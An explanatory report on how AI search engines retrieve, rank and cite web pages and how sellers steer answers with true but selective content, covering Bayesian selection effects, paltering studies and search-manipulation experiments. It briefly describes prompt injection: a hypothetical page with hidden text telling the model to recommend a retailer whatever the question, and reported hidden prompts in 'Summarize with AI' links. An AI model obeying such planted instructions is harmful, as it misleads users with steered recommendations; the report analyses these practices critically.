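# Steering AI search answers with true content: ranking manipulation, generative engine optimization and responsibility for the result

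## How AI search answers are made, and how outsiders influence them

An AI search engine retrieves web pages for a question and has a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) write an answer from them. Researchers also call it a "generative engine" or "answer engine". Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, separates two kinds in *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025): chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer in conversation and take follow-up questions, and summaries such as Google's AI Overviews, which usually appear above an ordinary list of links.

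Both kinds now reach a large share of the public. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and about four in ten said they use chatbots to look for information. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, asked whether people "ever" read the summaries, so the 60% includes occasional readers. Another 10% were not sure. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports that about 30% of UK searches show an AI overview and that 53% of UK adults say they see such summaries often, mostly without having looked for them.

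Anyone with something to sell or a view to spread has a reason to care what AI search answers contain. Outsiders can change an answer without publishing anything false, by changing which pages the engine retrieves and how those pages are written.

### One question on its way through the engine

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine that a user, Alice, asks ChatGPT for the best office chair. A retailer, ErgoChair, has hired a firm to make its chairs more likely to appear in the reply.

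The engine may not search the web at all, because a language model can also answer from its training. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Search*, says that ChatGPT searches automatically when a question might benefit from information on the web. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that Schulte and colleagues tested one ChatGPT configuration on a small set of Swiss queries and found that 57.8% of runs involved no web search. Google, similarly, doesn't always show a summary. Xu and colleagues, whom Martinez also covers, found one on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries, but on 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions. Alice asked a question, so she has a good chance of getting a summary.

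If a search does run, the engine seldom uses Alice's exact words. Google's guide for website owners describes a method called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. For a user who wants to fix a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". ChatGPT can search in rounds, sending a rewritten query to an outside search provider and then narrower ones once the first results arrive. If a user has turned on ChatGPT's memory feature, it can also add stored facts to the query, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks about restaurants may get a search for vegan restaurants in that city. Alice's question might become "best ergonomic office chair 2026" and "office chair lower back pain review", and the same question from her neighbour might produce different queries.

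The number of queries an engine sends per prompt depends on the product. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press explainer, cites a count by Peec AI, a vendor of tracking tools, of 2.1 queries per prompt for ChatGPT and 6.8 for Grok. It also reports that the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations and found that in 21 of them the first search named a brand the user had not typed. The sample is tiny and comes from someone in the trade, but if the finding holds up, part of Alice's shortlist exists before the engine has fetched any pages.

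The rewritten queries go to the retriever, the part of the engine that finds candidate pages and orders them. Wen and colleagues describe a common design with two passes. A quick match, for instance on shared keywords, cuts the index down to a manageable set. A slower pass, called reranking, then orders those candidates by similarity of meaning, often by turning the query and each page into lists of numbers and measuring how closely the lists point in the same direction. Only the top *k* pages go forward, where *k* is a fixed number. Their text forms the context, the retrieved text that the language model receives for this question. If *k* is ten, the page in eleventh place contributes nothing, but a very small change in its score can bring it in. The companies do not publish their versions in detail, though Google states that its AI features use its core ranking systems to retrieve pages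 from its ordinary Search index.

The generator, a language model, then reads the retrieved pages, writes a few paragraphs about chairs, and adds citations to some of the text. Mohanadasan found citations for only 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages. In a count by Semrush, another vendor, Gemini averaged 3.3 sources per answer and ChatGPT 15.4, and many answers named a brand without citing it. Citations are a poor record of influence because, as Martinez points out, a page can shape an answer without being linked, or be linked without contributing anything.

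### Where an outsider can act

ErgoChair's hired firm cannot make ChatGPT search, and it cannot edit the answer. It can work on a good deal of what lies between.

The firm can first make sure that search engines can access its pages. Google requires a page to be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet before it can feature in an AI summary, and OpenAI tells site owners to let in its crawler, the program that collects pages for ChatGPT search. Next, the firm can guess at the rewritten queries and publish text to match them, which Wen and colleagues call a retrieval booster. They pair it with a ranking shifter, text that changes how the generator describes and ranks the product once the page is in the context. The text doesn't have to be on ErgoChair's own site. Commercial providers also place posts on outside platforms such as Reddit, choosing the ones that a given engine tends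 to cite for the topic. Engine operators set some limits. For example, Google's spam policy prohibits making separate pages for every variation of a query mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

These efforts multiply. Martinez writes the chance that an answer cites a given page as

$$\Pr(\text{cited}) = \Pr(\text{search runs}) \times \Pr(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search runs}) \times \Pr(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

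Suppose that search runs 42% of the time, roughly the rate in the Swiss test, that the retriever finds ErgoChair's page in one of every five searches, and that the generator cites the page in half of those cases. The page is then cited about 4% of the time. Better wording could raise that to about 8% at most, even if the generator cited the page every time it was retrieved, because most of the loss happens in the search and retrieval steps. This limit explains why the commercial providers in Wen and colleagues' comparison work on both retrieval and wording.

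The firm does this work with only a partial view of how an engine produces its answers, because website owners generally cannot see the full set of retrieved pages, the reranking scores or the internal state of the generator. They can see the answers, so vendors repeatedly put the same questions to the engines and log which brands and pages appear. The operators have recently begun to share some data. Google's Search Console now shows how a site's content performs in AI features, and in February 2026 Microsoft's Bing began to preview a dashboard which, Rijo reports, gives citation counts and the queries that the engine used to retrieve pages. These tools help site owners with their own pages but do not give Alice the list of pages that lost out.

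Single observations are also unreliable. Wen and colleagues asked seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions and a reworded version of each. For all 30 questions, the Gemini models cited a different set of websites after the rewording. One answer to Alice that features ErgoChair is therefore weak evidence that anyone's efforts put it there.

### From SEO to GEO

People influenced search results long before there were language models. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing pages, or the links to them, so that the pages rank higher in search results. Site owners began doing this in the mid-1990s, when the first search engines were cataloguing the web, and it has been a contest between them and the search engines' operators nearly from the start. When Google began to rank pages partly by the links pointing to them, people bought and traded links, and Google adjusted its systems in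 response.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing or placing content so that AI search engines retrieve, cite or recommend it. The term comes from a paper that Pranjal Aggarwal of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and five co-authors posted on 16 November 2023, nine months after Microsoft launched Bing Chat. They tested whether rewriting a page the generator had already received would increase that page's share of the answer. Marketers use several other names for much the same thing, most commonly "answer engine optimization". Rijo sorts the tactics into changes to content, work on third-party coverage and reviews, and technical matters such as crawler permissions.

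It is debatable how separate GEO is from SEO. Google says that established SEO practices still apply, because its AI features rest on its core ranking systems, and that site owners can ignore many of the special "hacks" being promoted. Google has an interest in saying so, but its reasoning is sound up to a point, since a page that the retriever cannot find will not reach the generator. However, a page can be cited without ranking well for the user's own words. Martinez cites an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which 53% of the websites cited by Google's AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary results, and 27% from the top hundred. Query fan-out is probably part of the reason, since a page that does not rank for "best office chair" can rank first for a narrower query that the user never sees.

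### A list and an answer

A results page leaves the comparison to the reader. Alice would see ten links, some with an advertising label, open three or four, and notice that one reviewer complains about something the others pass over. With a written answer the comparison comes ready-made, and so does the choice of what to compare. Wen and colleagues set Amazon's results for "ergonomic gaming chair" beside a language model's recommendations. Amazon's order largely followed sales, reviews and paid placement, while the model put the weight on lumbar support and long-term comfort. For many buyers those are better criteria. But the user did not pick them, and a seller whose chair is strong on lumbar support and weak elsewhere would be glad of them. (Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to GEO. Two screens side by side cannot separate the effect of optimization from what the model would have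 written anyway.)

Wen and colleagues' larger claim is that people are less able to understand and challenge a recommendation when it comes in a synthesized answer. Users cannot see which options the engine excluded, and if they ask for reasons, the same opaque system produces them. Users can still click the citations, as they could the links before, but Wen and colleagues argue that these lead only to pages that passed the engine's filter. That seems right about what users can see, but it doesn't show how they behave. The paper bases its claim that users over-trust fluent output on older research into automation, and did not compare readers of ranked lists with readers of synthesized answers. Ranked lists also steer people, many of whom never get past the first few links.

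### Four pages about one chair

Influence of this kind runs from the harmless to the fraudulent. Suppose, to extend the example, that ErgoChair's best model has excellent back support and a ten-year warranty on the frame, and that its seat foam goes flat after about a year of daily use. Its hired firm could put up any of these pages:

1. A page that gives the support, the warranty and the foam problem, with a clearer title and a layout that crawlers can read, so that engines find it more easily.
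2. A page that gives the support and the warranty, accurately, and leaves out the foam.
3. A page that reports a durability award which the chair never won.
4. A page with text that human visitors cannot see, instructing the language model to recommend ErgoChair whatever the question.

Real incidents resemble the invented award and the hidden instruction. Wen and colleagues mention a 2026 case in China, recorded by the OECD's incident monitor, in which language models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products. They also mention a Microsoft report on hidden prompts inside "Summarize with AI" links that steered assistants toward particular companies. False pages and hidden instructions do serious damage, but it is easy to see what is wrong with them. This report focuses on the two true pages, the one that someone has made easier to find and the one that doesn't mention the foam.

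Published criteria for separating acceptable optimization from manipulation would mostly accept both true pages. Wen and colleagues call an actor benign if it preserves truthfulness and verifiability, and malicious if it fabricates statistics, fakes endorsements or injects prompts. Martinez proposes four tests: whether the facts and qualifications remain true, whether the evidence is authentic, whether the page is free of hidden commands to the model, and whether it discloses its commercial intent and treats competitors fairly. The page without the foam can pass all four, because its facts are true and checkable, it contains no commands to the model, and its commercial purpose is plain from its being a product page on a retailer's own site. Martinez's first test would rule out deleting a warning about the foam, but not publishing a page that never carried one. This is not a marginal case,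 since Wen and colleagues note that commercial optimization often works through accurate content that complies with the operators' policies.

Suppose the engine retrieves that page, along with two honest, favourable reviews by people who used the chair for a week. Alice reads that ErgoChair has adjustable lumbar support and a ten-year frame warranty, and that two reviewers found it comfortable through long working days. She concludes that the chair will last, and buys one. She has received a true but misleading answer, one that leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief even though every statement in it is true. If the generator had added that the whole chair lasts ten years, the answer would have been false and the fault easy to locate. Whether an answer misleads also depends on the question, since the same sentences would be a good reply to someone who asked only whether the chair has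 lumbar support. Nobody has to intend the result. The reviewers had no way of knowing about the foam after only a week, and an unlucky retrieval could have produced the same context without any hired firm.

Alice is misled even though each part of the process passes its check. The pages are true, and the retriever returned pages that are relevant to the question. The generator was faithful to them, meaning that the pages support each statement it wrote. But true reports can together mislead when somebody or something has selected them, as happened here. The retailer, the operator of the retriever and the maker of the language model can each point to a part that worked as it should.

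## How true statements, selected, create a false impression

Alice's false belief about the chair comes from how the sentences in her answer were selected, which checking them one by one would not reveal. A small example with exact numbers shows how much selection can matter.

### Thirty tests, five of them shown

Suppose a product is either good or bad, and a reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. Thirty independent testers have each tried the product once and reported the result honestly. Each test favours the product with probability 2/3 if it is good and 1/3 if it is bad. Ten of the thirty tests favour it.

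By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies her starting odds, here 1 to 1, by how many times more probable the evidence is if the product is good than if it is bad. A favourable test doubles the odds, because (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and an unfavourable one halves them. Someone who reads all thirty tests therefore ends with odds of

$$1 \times 2^{10} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1024},$$

which means a probability of 1/1025, or about 0.001, that the product is good.

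A second reader sees only five of the favourable test reports and takes them for a random sample. Her odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, so she puts the probability at 32/33, or about 0.97. Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the sample is wrong. Five reports drawn at random from these thirty would all be favourable only about once in 565 draws.

A third reader sees the same five reports but knows that a seller went through all thirty and picked out five favourable ones. She learns only that there were at least five to pick. Write *X* for the number of favourable tests. A good product would almost certainly have five or more. A bad one would have ten on average, so it would very probably have five or more as well:

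$$\Pr(X \ge 5 \mid \text{bad}) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{4} \binom{30}{j}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{j}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{30-j} \approx 0.988.$$

Her odds are about 1/0.988, or a probability of 0.503. She has learned almost nothing from the same true reports that led the second reader to a probability of 0.97.

Even a little suspicion makes a large difference. Let *s* be the reader's probability that a seller picked the five tests, with 1 − *s* left for a random draw. Her odds are then

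$$\frac{(1-s)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{5} + s}{(1-s)\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{5} + 0.988\,s}.$$

If *s* is 1%, she ends at 0.91, and if it is 10%, at 0.68. The drop is steep because a random sample of five tests would all be favourable only about 13% of the time even for a good product, whereas a seller who is picking can produce five favourable tests almost every time. Five favourable tests are therefore a sign of picking, which a careful seller can hide by including an unfavourable one. The mix looks balanced, but four favourable tests and one unfavourable one still bring an unsuspecting reader to odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

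The calculation doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the retriever ranks pages that praise the product higher, perhaps because their wording is closer to "best office chair", the second reader's error is just as large. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou found in *JANUS* (2026) that the generator can add its own slant when it has a goal, but even a perfectly balanced summary of five favourable pages can pass on the error.

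### When a sceptical reader can undo the selection

The third reader avoided being misled because she knew about the seller. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses how far such knowledge can protect a buyer. In its model, a salesman has a fixed number of facts about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, for instance because the buyer can verify them or the law punishes false advertising. The buyer knows that his commission rises with the quantity he sells, and she can tell when he is withholding something.

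Under these conditions the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. Suppose the buyer in the thirty-test example sees five favourable tests and knows that 25 are missing. If she treated the missing ones as average, any salesman with better news than that would show it to stand out. Only salesmen with worse news would then stay silent, so she would have to lower her opinion of the missing tests, which would give the best of the remaining salesmen a reason to disclose too. Economists call this process unravelling. It stops when the buyer assumes that every missing test is unfavourable. Five favourable tests and 25 missing ones then give odds of 2⁵ × 2⁻²⁵, about one in a million, so the salesman does better to show all ten of his favourable tests. That brings the odds to 2¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 1/1024, the same as if the buyer had read all thirty, so he gains nothing by hiding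 the other twenty. Milgrom notes that the economist Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument.

The result weakens once the buyer's attention is limited. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer isn't fooled, because she knows she is seeing the best *k*, but she doesn't learn the rest. The reader at 0.503 was in much the same position. AI search has a similar limit, because only a fixed number of pages reach the context. More room would help the reader, but slowly. Ten hand-picked favourable tests would bring her to 0.64, and the seller in the example could not have filled an eleventh slot.

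Unravelling also requires the buyer to know that the missing evidence exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper, models sellers whose tests sometimes come back inconclusive. In its model, a seller announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller has a bad result or nothing to report. A low-quality product therefore passes for something slightly better than it is, and some information always stays hidden, however well the buyer reasons.

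Alice knows much less than this buyer. If an answer doesn't mention the foam, perhaps nobody has tested the seat for a year, or perhaps somebody has and the crawler missed the page, the retriever ranked it eleventh, or the generator dropped it to save space. She also can't see from the answer how many pages were available, and without that number even a reader who is certain that a seller picked the pages can't correct for the selection. If only six tests existed and a seller picked five favourable ones, they would still justify a probability of 256/269, or 0.95. With thirty tests, the same five would justify only 0.50.

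She may not know whose interests lie behind the answer. ErgoChair's motive is obvious on its own site, but the answer mixes that page with reviews and forum posts, some of which a hired firm may have placed. The generator receives more information than she does, including the pages' addresses, and could in principle discount a seller's claims. But it works from the pages the retriever passed on, which don't show what the retriever left out.

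Even readers who have all the relevant knowledge often fail to use it. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold a piece of information and a receiver had to act on what they were told. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Alice gets little such feedback because she buys an office chair only every few years, and by the time the foam goes flat she may not connect it with a search she made a year earlier.

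Competition between sellers might do some of this for her. ErgoChair's rivals have a reason to publish a durability test of its seat. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined whether such competition brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, and that it is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed one. It can help such a reader when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The interests of rival office-chair sellers are opposed up to a point, but a firm that exposes one competitor shares the benefit with all the others. The rival's page also has to be retrieved, and the ten pages in the context may all present one side of a dispute even when the web contains every side.

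Alice could also check the answer by asking a second engine. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) ran 11,000 real queries through five systems and warned that people who ask the same thing on different platforms could get structurally different answers without knowing it. If the two answers differed, Alice would at least know that somebody or something had selected what to include. But if the same favourable pages rank well everywhere, the answers will agree, and she may well take that as confirmation.

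### What an answer implies without stating it

Alice also made a mistake that has more to do with conversation than with sampling. Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, meaning that he says enough, says what he believes, stays relevant and is clear. When someone's words alone would fall short of this, listeners supply whatever extra meaning would make sense of them, which Grice called an implicature. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, though the professor hasn't written that and could go on to praise the student's philosophical work without contradicting himself.

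Alice asked for the best office chair and got a reply about lumbar support, a frame warranty and comfort. She assumes that an adviser who knew that the seat goes flat within a year would have mentioned it. The omission suggests that the adviser doesn't know of a serious defect, but to conclude that there is none, she must also assume that the adviser would have known. That assumption is safe with a professor who taught the student for three years. Readers are inclined to make it with an AI search engine too, because the engine appears to have consulted the whole web, although its generator has read perhaps ten pages. They will draw the inference whether or not a language model can imply anything in Grice's sense, which is open to dispute because his account relies on the speaker's intentions.

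People who want to mislead without lying use this habit. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. It distinguishes this from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which means staying silent while someone keeps a false belief. Suppose a mechanic has had to revive a car twice in the past year. If someone asks the owner whether the car has ever had problems, and the owner replies that it started last week at −5 °F, the owner is paltering. Leaving the foam off ErgoChair's page could be either an omission or a palter. It is a palter if the retailer put the ten-year frame warranty at the top so that readers would think the whole chair was durable.

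Rogers and colleagues tested paltering by having 80 students play the owner of a plot of land, who earned a larger cash bonus for a higher sale price. A trained confederate played a buyer who secretly planned a commercial development, the use that would make the land most valuable. When the student asked about the plan, the buyer told the truth, lied by claiming to plan housing, or paltered with true but misleading remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards, 92% of the sellers who heard the truth believed that the buyer planned a commercial development, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The sellers' lowest acceptable prices averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The difference between palter and lie was not statistically significant on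 either measure, though a study of 80 people could easily miss a modest difference.

People who palter judge it less harshly than the people they mislead do. In an online experiment, Rogers and colleagues had 550 people choose between telling a car buyer the truth and misleading him. When the misleading option was a palter, 71% chose it, compared with 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie had an 80% chance of leading to a sale and the palter only 60%. On a seven-point scale of ethics, participants rated the palter 4.05 and the lie 2.12. Once the students who had sold the land learned of the buyer's real plan, they rated truthful buyers 5.99 out of 7 for honesty, palterers 2.98 and liars 2.32. The difference between palterers and liars was again not significant.

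The paper also reports that 52% of 184 executives said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, but this survey result needs more caution than the land and car experiments. One of the paper's authors is Francesca Gino, whom Harvard found to have committed research misconduct in other papers, a finding she disputes. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where her collaborators record who handled the data, three of the four who responded say she was involved in collecting data for the executive survey but not for the paper's other studies, and the fourth doesn't know.

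Rogers and colleagues also found that people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct question than when the speaker volunteers it. An AI search answer is always a reply to a question, usually a direct one. The retailer wrote its page without having heard Alice's question, so its true statements may have been unprompted when it published them and become a reply only when the engine used them.

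### Whether misleading is better than lying

Many people share the palterers' view that a misleading truth is less wrong than a lie. The philosopher Jennifer Saul rejects it in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). She imagines George, who wants to kill Frieda and has cooked her dinner in peanut oil, knowing she has a deadly peanut allergy. Frieda asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal. He can truthfully say no, or he can lie and say the food is safe. It is very hard to believe that the truthful answer makes him any better. Saul concludes that when the aim and the outcome are the same, misleading is not in itself morally preferable to lying. She allows exceptions for settings such as courtrooms, where an opposing lawyer is expected to press a witness on an evasive answer. She also thinks that choosing to mislead can reveal something about a person's character, since some people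 avoid lying out of a sincere, if mistaken, moral scruple. That might explain why misleading seems better than lying even if it isn't.

Jonathan Adler defended the common view that lying is worse than misleading in 1997, arguing that the listener shares the blame for a misleading truth because she drew the false conclusion herself. Jonathan Webber gave a different defence in "Liar!" (2013), a reply to Saul. Someone who catches a liar can no longer trust what he states or what he implies, but someone who catches a misleader can still trust his literal words, and Webber thinks that trust is worth preserving. Clea Rees argued in "Better Lie!" (2014) that misleading is generally worse. A liar needs his victim only to believe what he states, but a misleader also needs her to work out his meaning on the assumption that he is being helpful, and so exploits a greater trust.

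The arguments that misleading is less wrong than lying depend on what the listener can do about it. Frieda can ask whether George used peanut oil, and he must then either admit it or lie. Adler's point about shared blame is much stronger when such a question would expose the truth. Alice can ask a chatbot a follow-up question, but she would have to think of asking about the foam, and the new search would have to find a page about it. Webber's argument holds up better, because Alice really can rely on the ten-year frame warranty and would be worse off if that were false too. But his argument also depends on a misled listener learning whom to distrust, and Alice doesn't know who selected the pages she relied on. If misleading is ever less wrong than lying because the listener can protect herself, that excuse is much weaker in AI search.

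### Experiments with readers

The thirty-test reader is an idealization. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments on how real readers respond to search results, with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to research the candidates in an election, two in the American experiments and three in the Indian one. Everyone in an experiment could reach the same web pages, but the order varied by group, so that pages favouring different candidates came first. Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift preferences by 20% or more, and called this the search engine manipulation effect. The often-cited figure of 80% applies only to some demographic groups.

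Epstein's group mostly reports what it calls vote manipulation power, the percentage increase in the number of people who favour the promoted candidate. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* explains that in a group that starts out evenly split, this equals the final margin between the candidates. A 20% shift therefore moves the split from 50–50 to 60–40, a net change of ten people in every hundred, which would still decide many elections.

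Epstein's group has repeated and extended the experiment several times. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a 2025 paper, reports that among 202 participants vote manipulation power rose from 14.3% after one search with biased results to 22.6% after the third. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, the group's 2024 replication, recounts an earlier version with more than 2,000 Americans, in which the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, so those who did may have shifted further simply because they read more of the results.

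There are other reasons for caution. In four of the five original experiments, Americans chose between candidates for prime minister of Australia, and most knew nothing about them. The researchers measured preferences right after the search, whereas real voters hear from many other sources before they vote. "This Is Not What We Ordered" (2021), by Tim Draws and colleagues, also casts doubt on the explanation. They gave people with mild views on five debated topics a set of results that was balanced overall, and varied only how strongly the ranking favoured one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the ranking. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they had opened. If that is right, rankings work mainly by influencing what people read. A written answer determines this more completely, since many readers will open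 nothing else.

None of these experiments distinguished true pages from false ones. A 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made a similar distinction, between vaccine stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation and sceptical stories they had not flagged. It covered 13,206 links about vaccines that circulated on Facebook in the first months of the US Covid vaccination campaign. In experiments with a total of 18,725 people, the researchers measured how vaccine stories affected readers' intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of each link, then multiplied this by the number of people who had seen it. A flagged story reduced that intention more per view than an unflagged sceptical one, but flagged stories drew only 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the total. The estimated overall effect of the unflagged sceptical stories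 was 46 times as large as that of the flagged ones.

One of these, a *Chicago Tribune* story viewed almost 55 million times, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that the authorities were investigating why. The report was accurate, but readers can't judge the vaccine's risk from it without knowing how many people had been vaccinated by then and how many would have died in any two weeks without a vaccine. As in the thirty-test example, they see one result without the others. The factor of 46 has two limitations. It is based on predicted intentions rather than observed vaccinations, and "unflagged" covers stories that no fact-checker had looked at as well as true ones. Still, the reasoning applies to search. Accurate content can do less harm per reader than a falsehood but more harm in total, because the filters that stop false pages let it through.

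The experiment closest to Alice's situation is in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,004 US adults saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a given topic had the same twelve results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which added no information to the page. A language model had written it from those twelve results, under an instruction to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

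Attitudes still moved in the direction of the summary. On a six-point scale, benefit summaries raised the average by 0.38 and harm summaries lowered it by 0.40, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Xu and colleagues also report effects on people's intentions and policy support, but in their detailed comparisons only the harm summaries had a significant effect on these. The benefit summaries worked best on people who knew little about the topic, who also have the most reason to search.

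Some of the summaries contained false claims, which Xu and colleagues corrected for the participants afterwards. The raw milk summary, for example, included the claim that raw milk contains bacteria that help lactose-intolerant people digest it, which the US Food and Drug Administration denies. Since the main analysis pools all four topics, it can't show how much of the effect came from selection alone. Participants also couldn't click on anything, didn't choose the question, and gave their opinions within minutes.

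The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the four results on the other side were still on the page for anyone to read, below or around the summary. Readers of a chatbot's answer don't have those results in view, and may not even read the whole answer. When Allu and Kagan paid people to search a catalogue of several thousand live events for *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), those using an AI chat often picked one of the first suggestions instead of examining the list.

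## Getting a page retrieved

Xu and colleagues tested summaries that all drew on the same twelve results, but an engine on the open web has to find pages itself. The firm ErgoChair hired therefore has to get the page that omits the foam through several search steps. These steps mostly compare a page's text with a query, and that comparison doesn't show what the page leaves out.

### Crawling and indexing

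Before anyone types a question, a crawler has to fetch the page and the search engine has to add it to an index, a table of which pages contain which words. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out.

Some publishers with good evidence refuse to let AI engines use their pages. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, put 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They found 21 well-known publishers that Gemini never cited, although Google Search and AI Overviews had each retrieved them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, the crawler name site owners use to tell Google not to train Gemini on their content or base its answers on it. They include Reuters, *Nature* and Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products. If Consumer Reports had run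 a long-term test of ErgoChair's seat, Gemini could not base an answer on it. Retailers have little reason to block an engine that might recommend their products, so blocking probably shifts the available evidence in sellers' favour.

Google says that blocking Google-Extended doesn't limit what AI Overviews can use. But Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews retrieved sites that block it less often than Google Search did, even after accounting for each site's popularity and subject. They found this surprising, and their comparison can't show why it happens.

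### Matching words and meanings

Once a query arrives, many engines begin with a keyword match. A standard formula for this, BM25, gives a page points for each query word it contains:

$$\text{IDF} \times \frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,L/\bar{L}\right)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs on the page, *L* is the page's length and *L̄* is the average page length in the collection. IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words, and *k*₁ and *b* are constants, often set to 1.2 and 0.75.

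Suppose ErgoChair's page uses "lumbar" twice in 300 words, and the average page in the collection has 600 words. The fraction is then 1.60. Using the word ten times would raise it only to 2.05, and further repetition could never take it past 2.2. If the firm instead expands the page to 1,200 words without adding another "lumbar", the fraction falls to 1.07, and the page loses a third of its points for that word.

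BM25 scores a page by the query words it contains, so the phrase "lumbar discomfort" adds nothing to a page's score when the user types "lower back pain". Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning, can match the two phrases because a good model places them close together. Both methods measure whether a page is about the query. A durability test headed "Seat foam compression after twelve months" is a poor match for "best ergonomic office chair 2026", while a retailer can put exactly those words in its title without saying anything false.

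Engines also often split pages into passages and score each one separately. The retriever can then select a paragraph about back support and omit a later one about the foam. Even with the fully honest version of ErgoChair's page, which reports the foam problem, the retrieved text could leave that problem out of the context.

A page's writing style may also affect whether it is retrieved. Grossman and colleagues cite several offline studies in which AI-based retrieval favoured text written by language models. If deployed engines have the same bias, a firm could make an accurate page more likely to be retrieved just by having a model reword it. The rewriting experiments described below suggest that this advantage is easily lost.

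### One question, several searches

An engine that splits a question into several searches has to merge the results. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a page 1/(κ + rank) points for each list it appears in and adds them up. With κ at its usual value of 60, a page that ranks first in one search and doesn't appear in the others gets 1/61, or 0.016. A page that ranks tenth in three searches gets 3/70, or 0.043. Under this method, a page that does moderately well in many searches will beat a page that is the best match for only one.

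Commercial providers try to match the many ways users might phrase a question. Wen and colleagues describe the aim as the highest average similarity between a text and those phrasings, subject to a limit on the text's length. Since one short text can't match every phrasing, providers have a language model generate many variants, each aimed at a different one. All of these variants can be true, but together they can fill several places in the context with one seller's point of view.

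Another approach is to make a single page answer more questions. In *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization*, Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos (2026) extract the things a page mentions and the relations between them. They then look up neighbouring concepts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and add short passages about any the page doesn't cover. Rewritten pages won citations about twice as often as they lost them. But the generator received the same five pages throughout, so the test didn't measure whether broader pages get retrieved more often. Such a tool might well flag the seat's durability as a gap in ErgoChair's page, and the retailer could ignore that suggestion and accept the others.

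### Dates, links and favoured sites

AI search engines tend to cite newer pages than ordinary search returns. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues ran 100 ranking questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars. For electronics, the median age of the pages they could date was 62 days for Claude, 80 for GPT-4o, 90 for Perplexity and 130 for Google Search. For cars, the medians were 148 to 217 days for the three AI engines and 493 for Google. However, they could date only 44% of Google's car pages. The comparison also doesn't show that the engines choose pages because they are recent. The engines may instead draw on publications that update often.

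If recency helps a page get retrieved, it helps sellers more than testers. ErgoChair can easily revise its page every month, while someone who spent a year using the chair will probably publish once.

Links have long helped pages rank in Google Search, and they presumably still help in AI Overviews, which use the same core ranking systems. However, small sites seem to have a better chance of a top position in an AI answer than in the ordinary list of results. Grossman and colleagues found that the top result in Google Search came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. Popularity isn't the same as links, so these figures don't directly show how much links matter.

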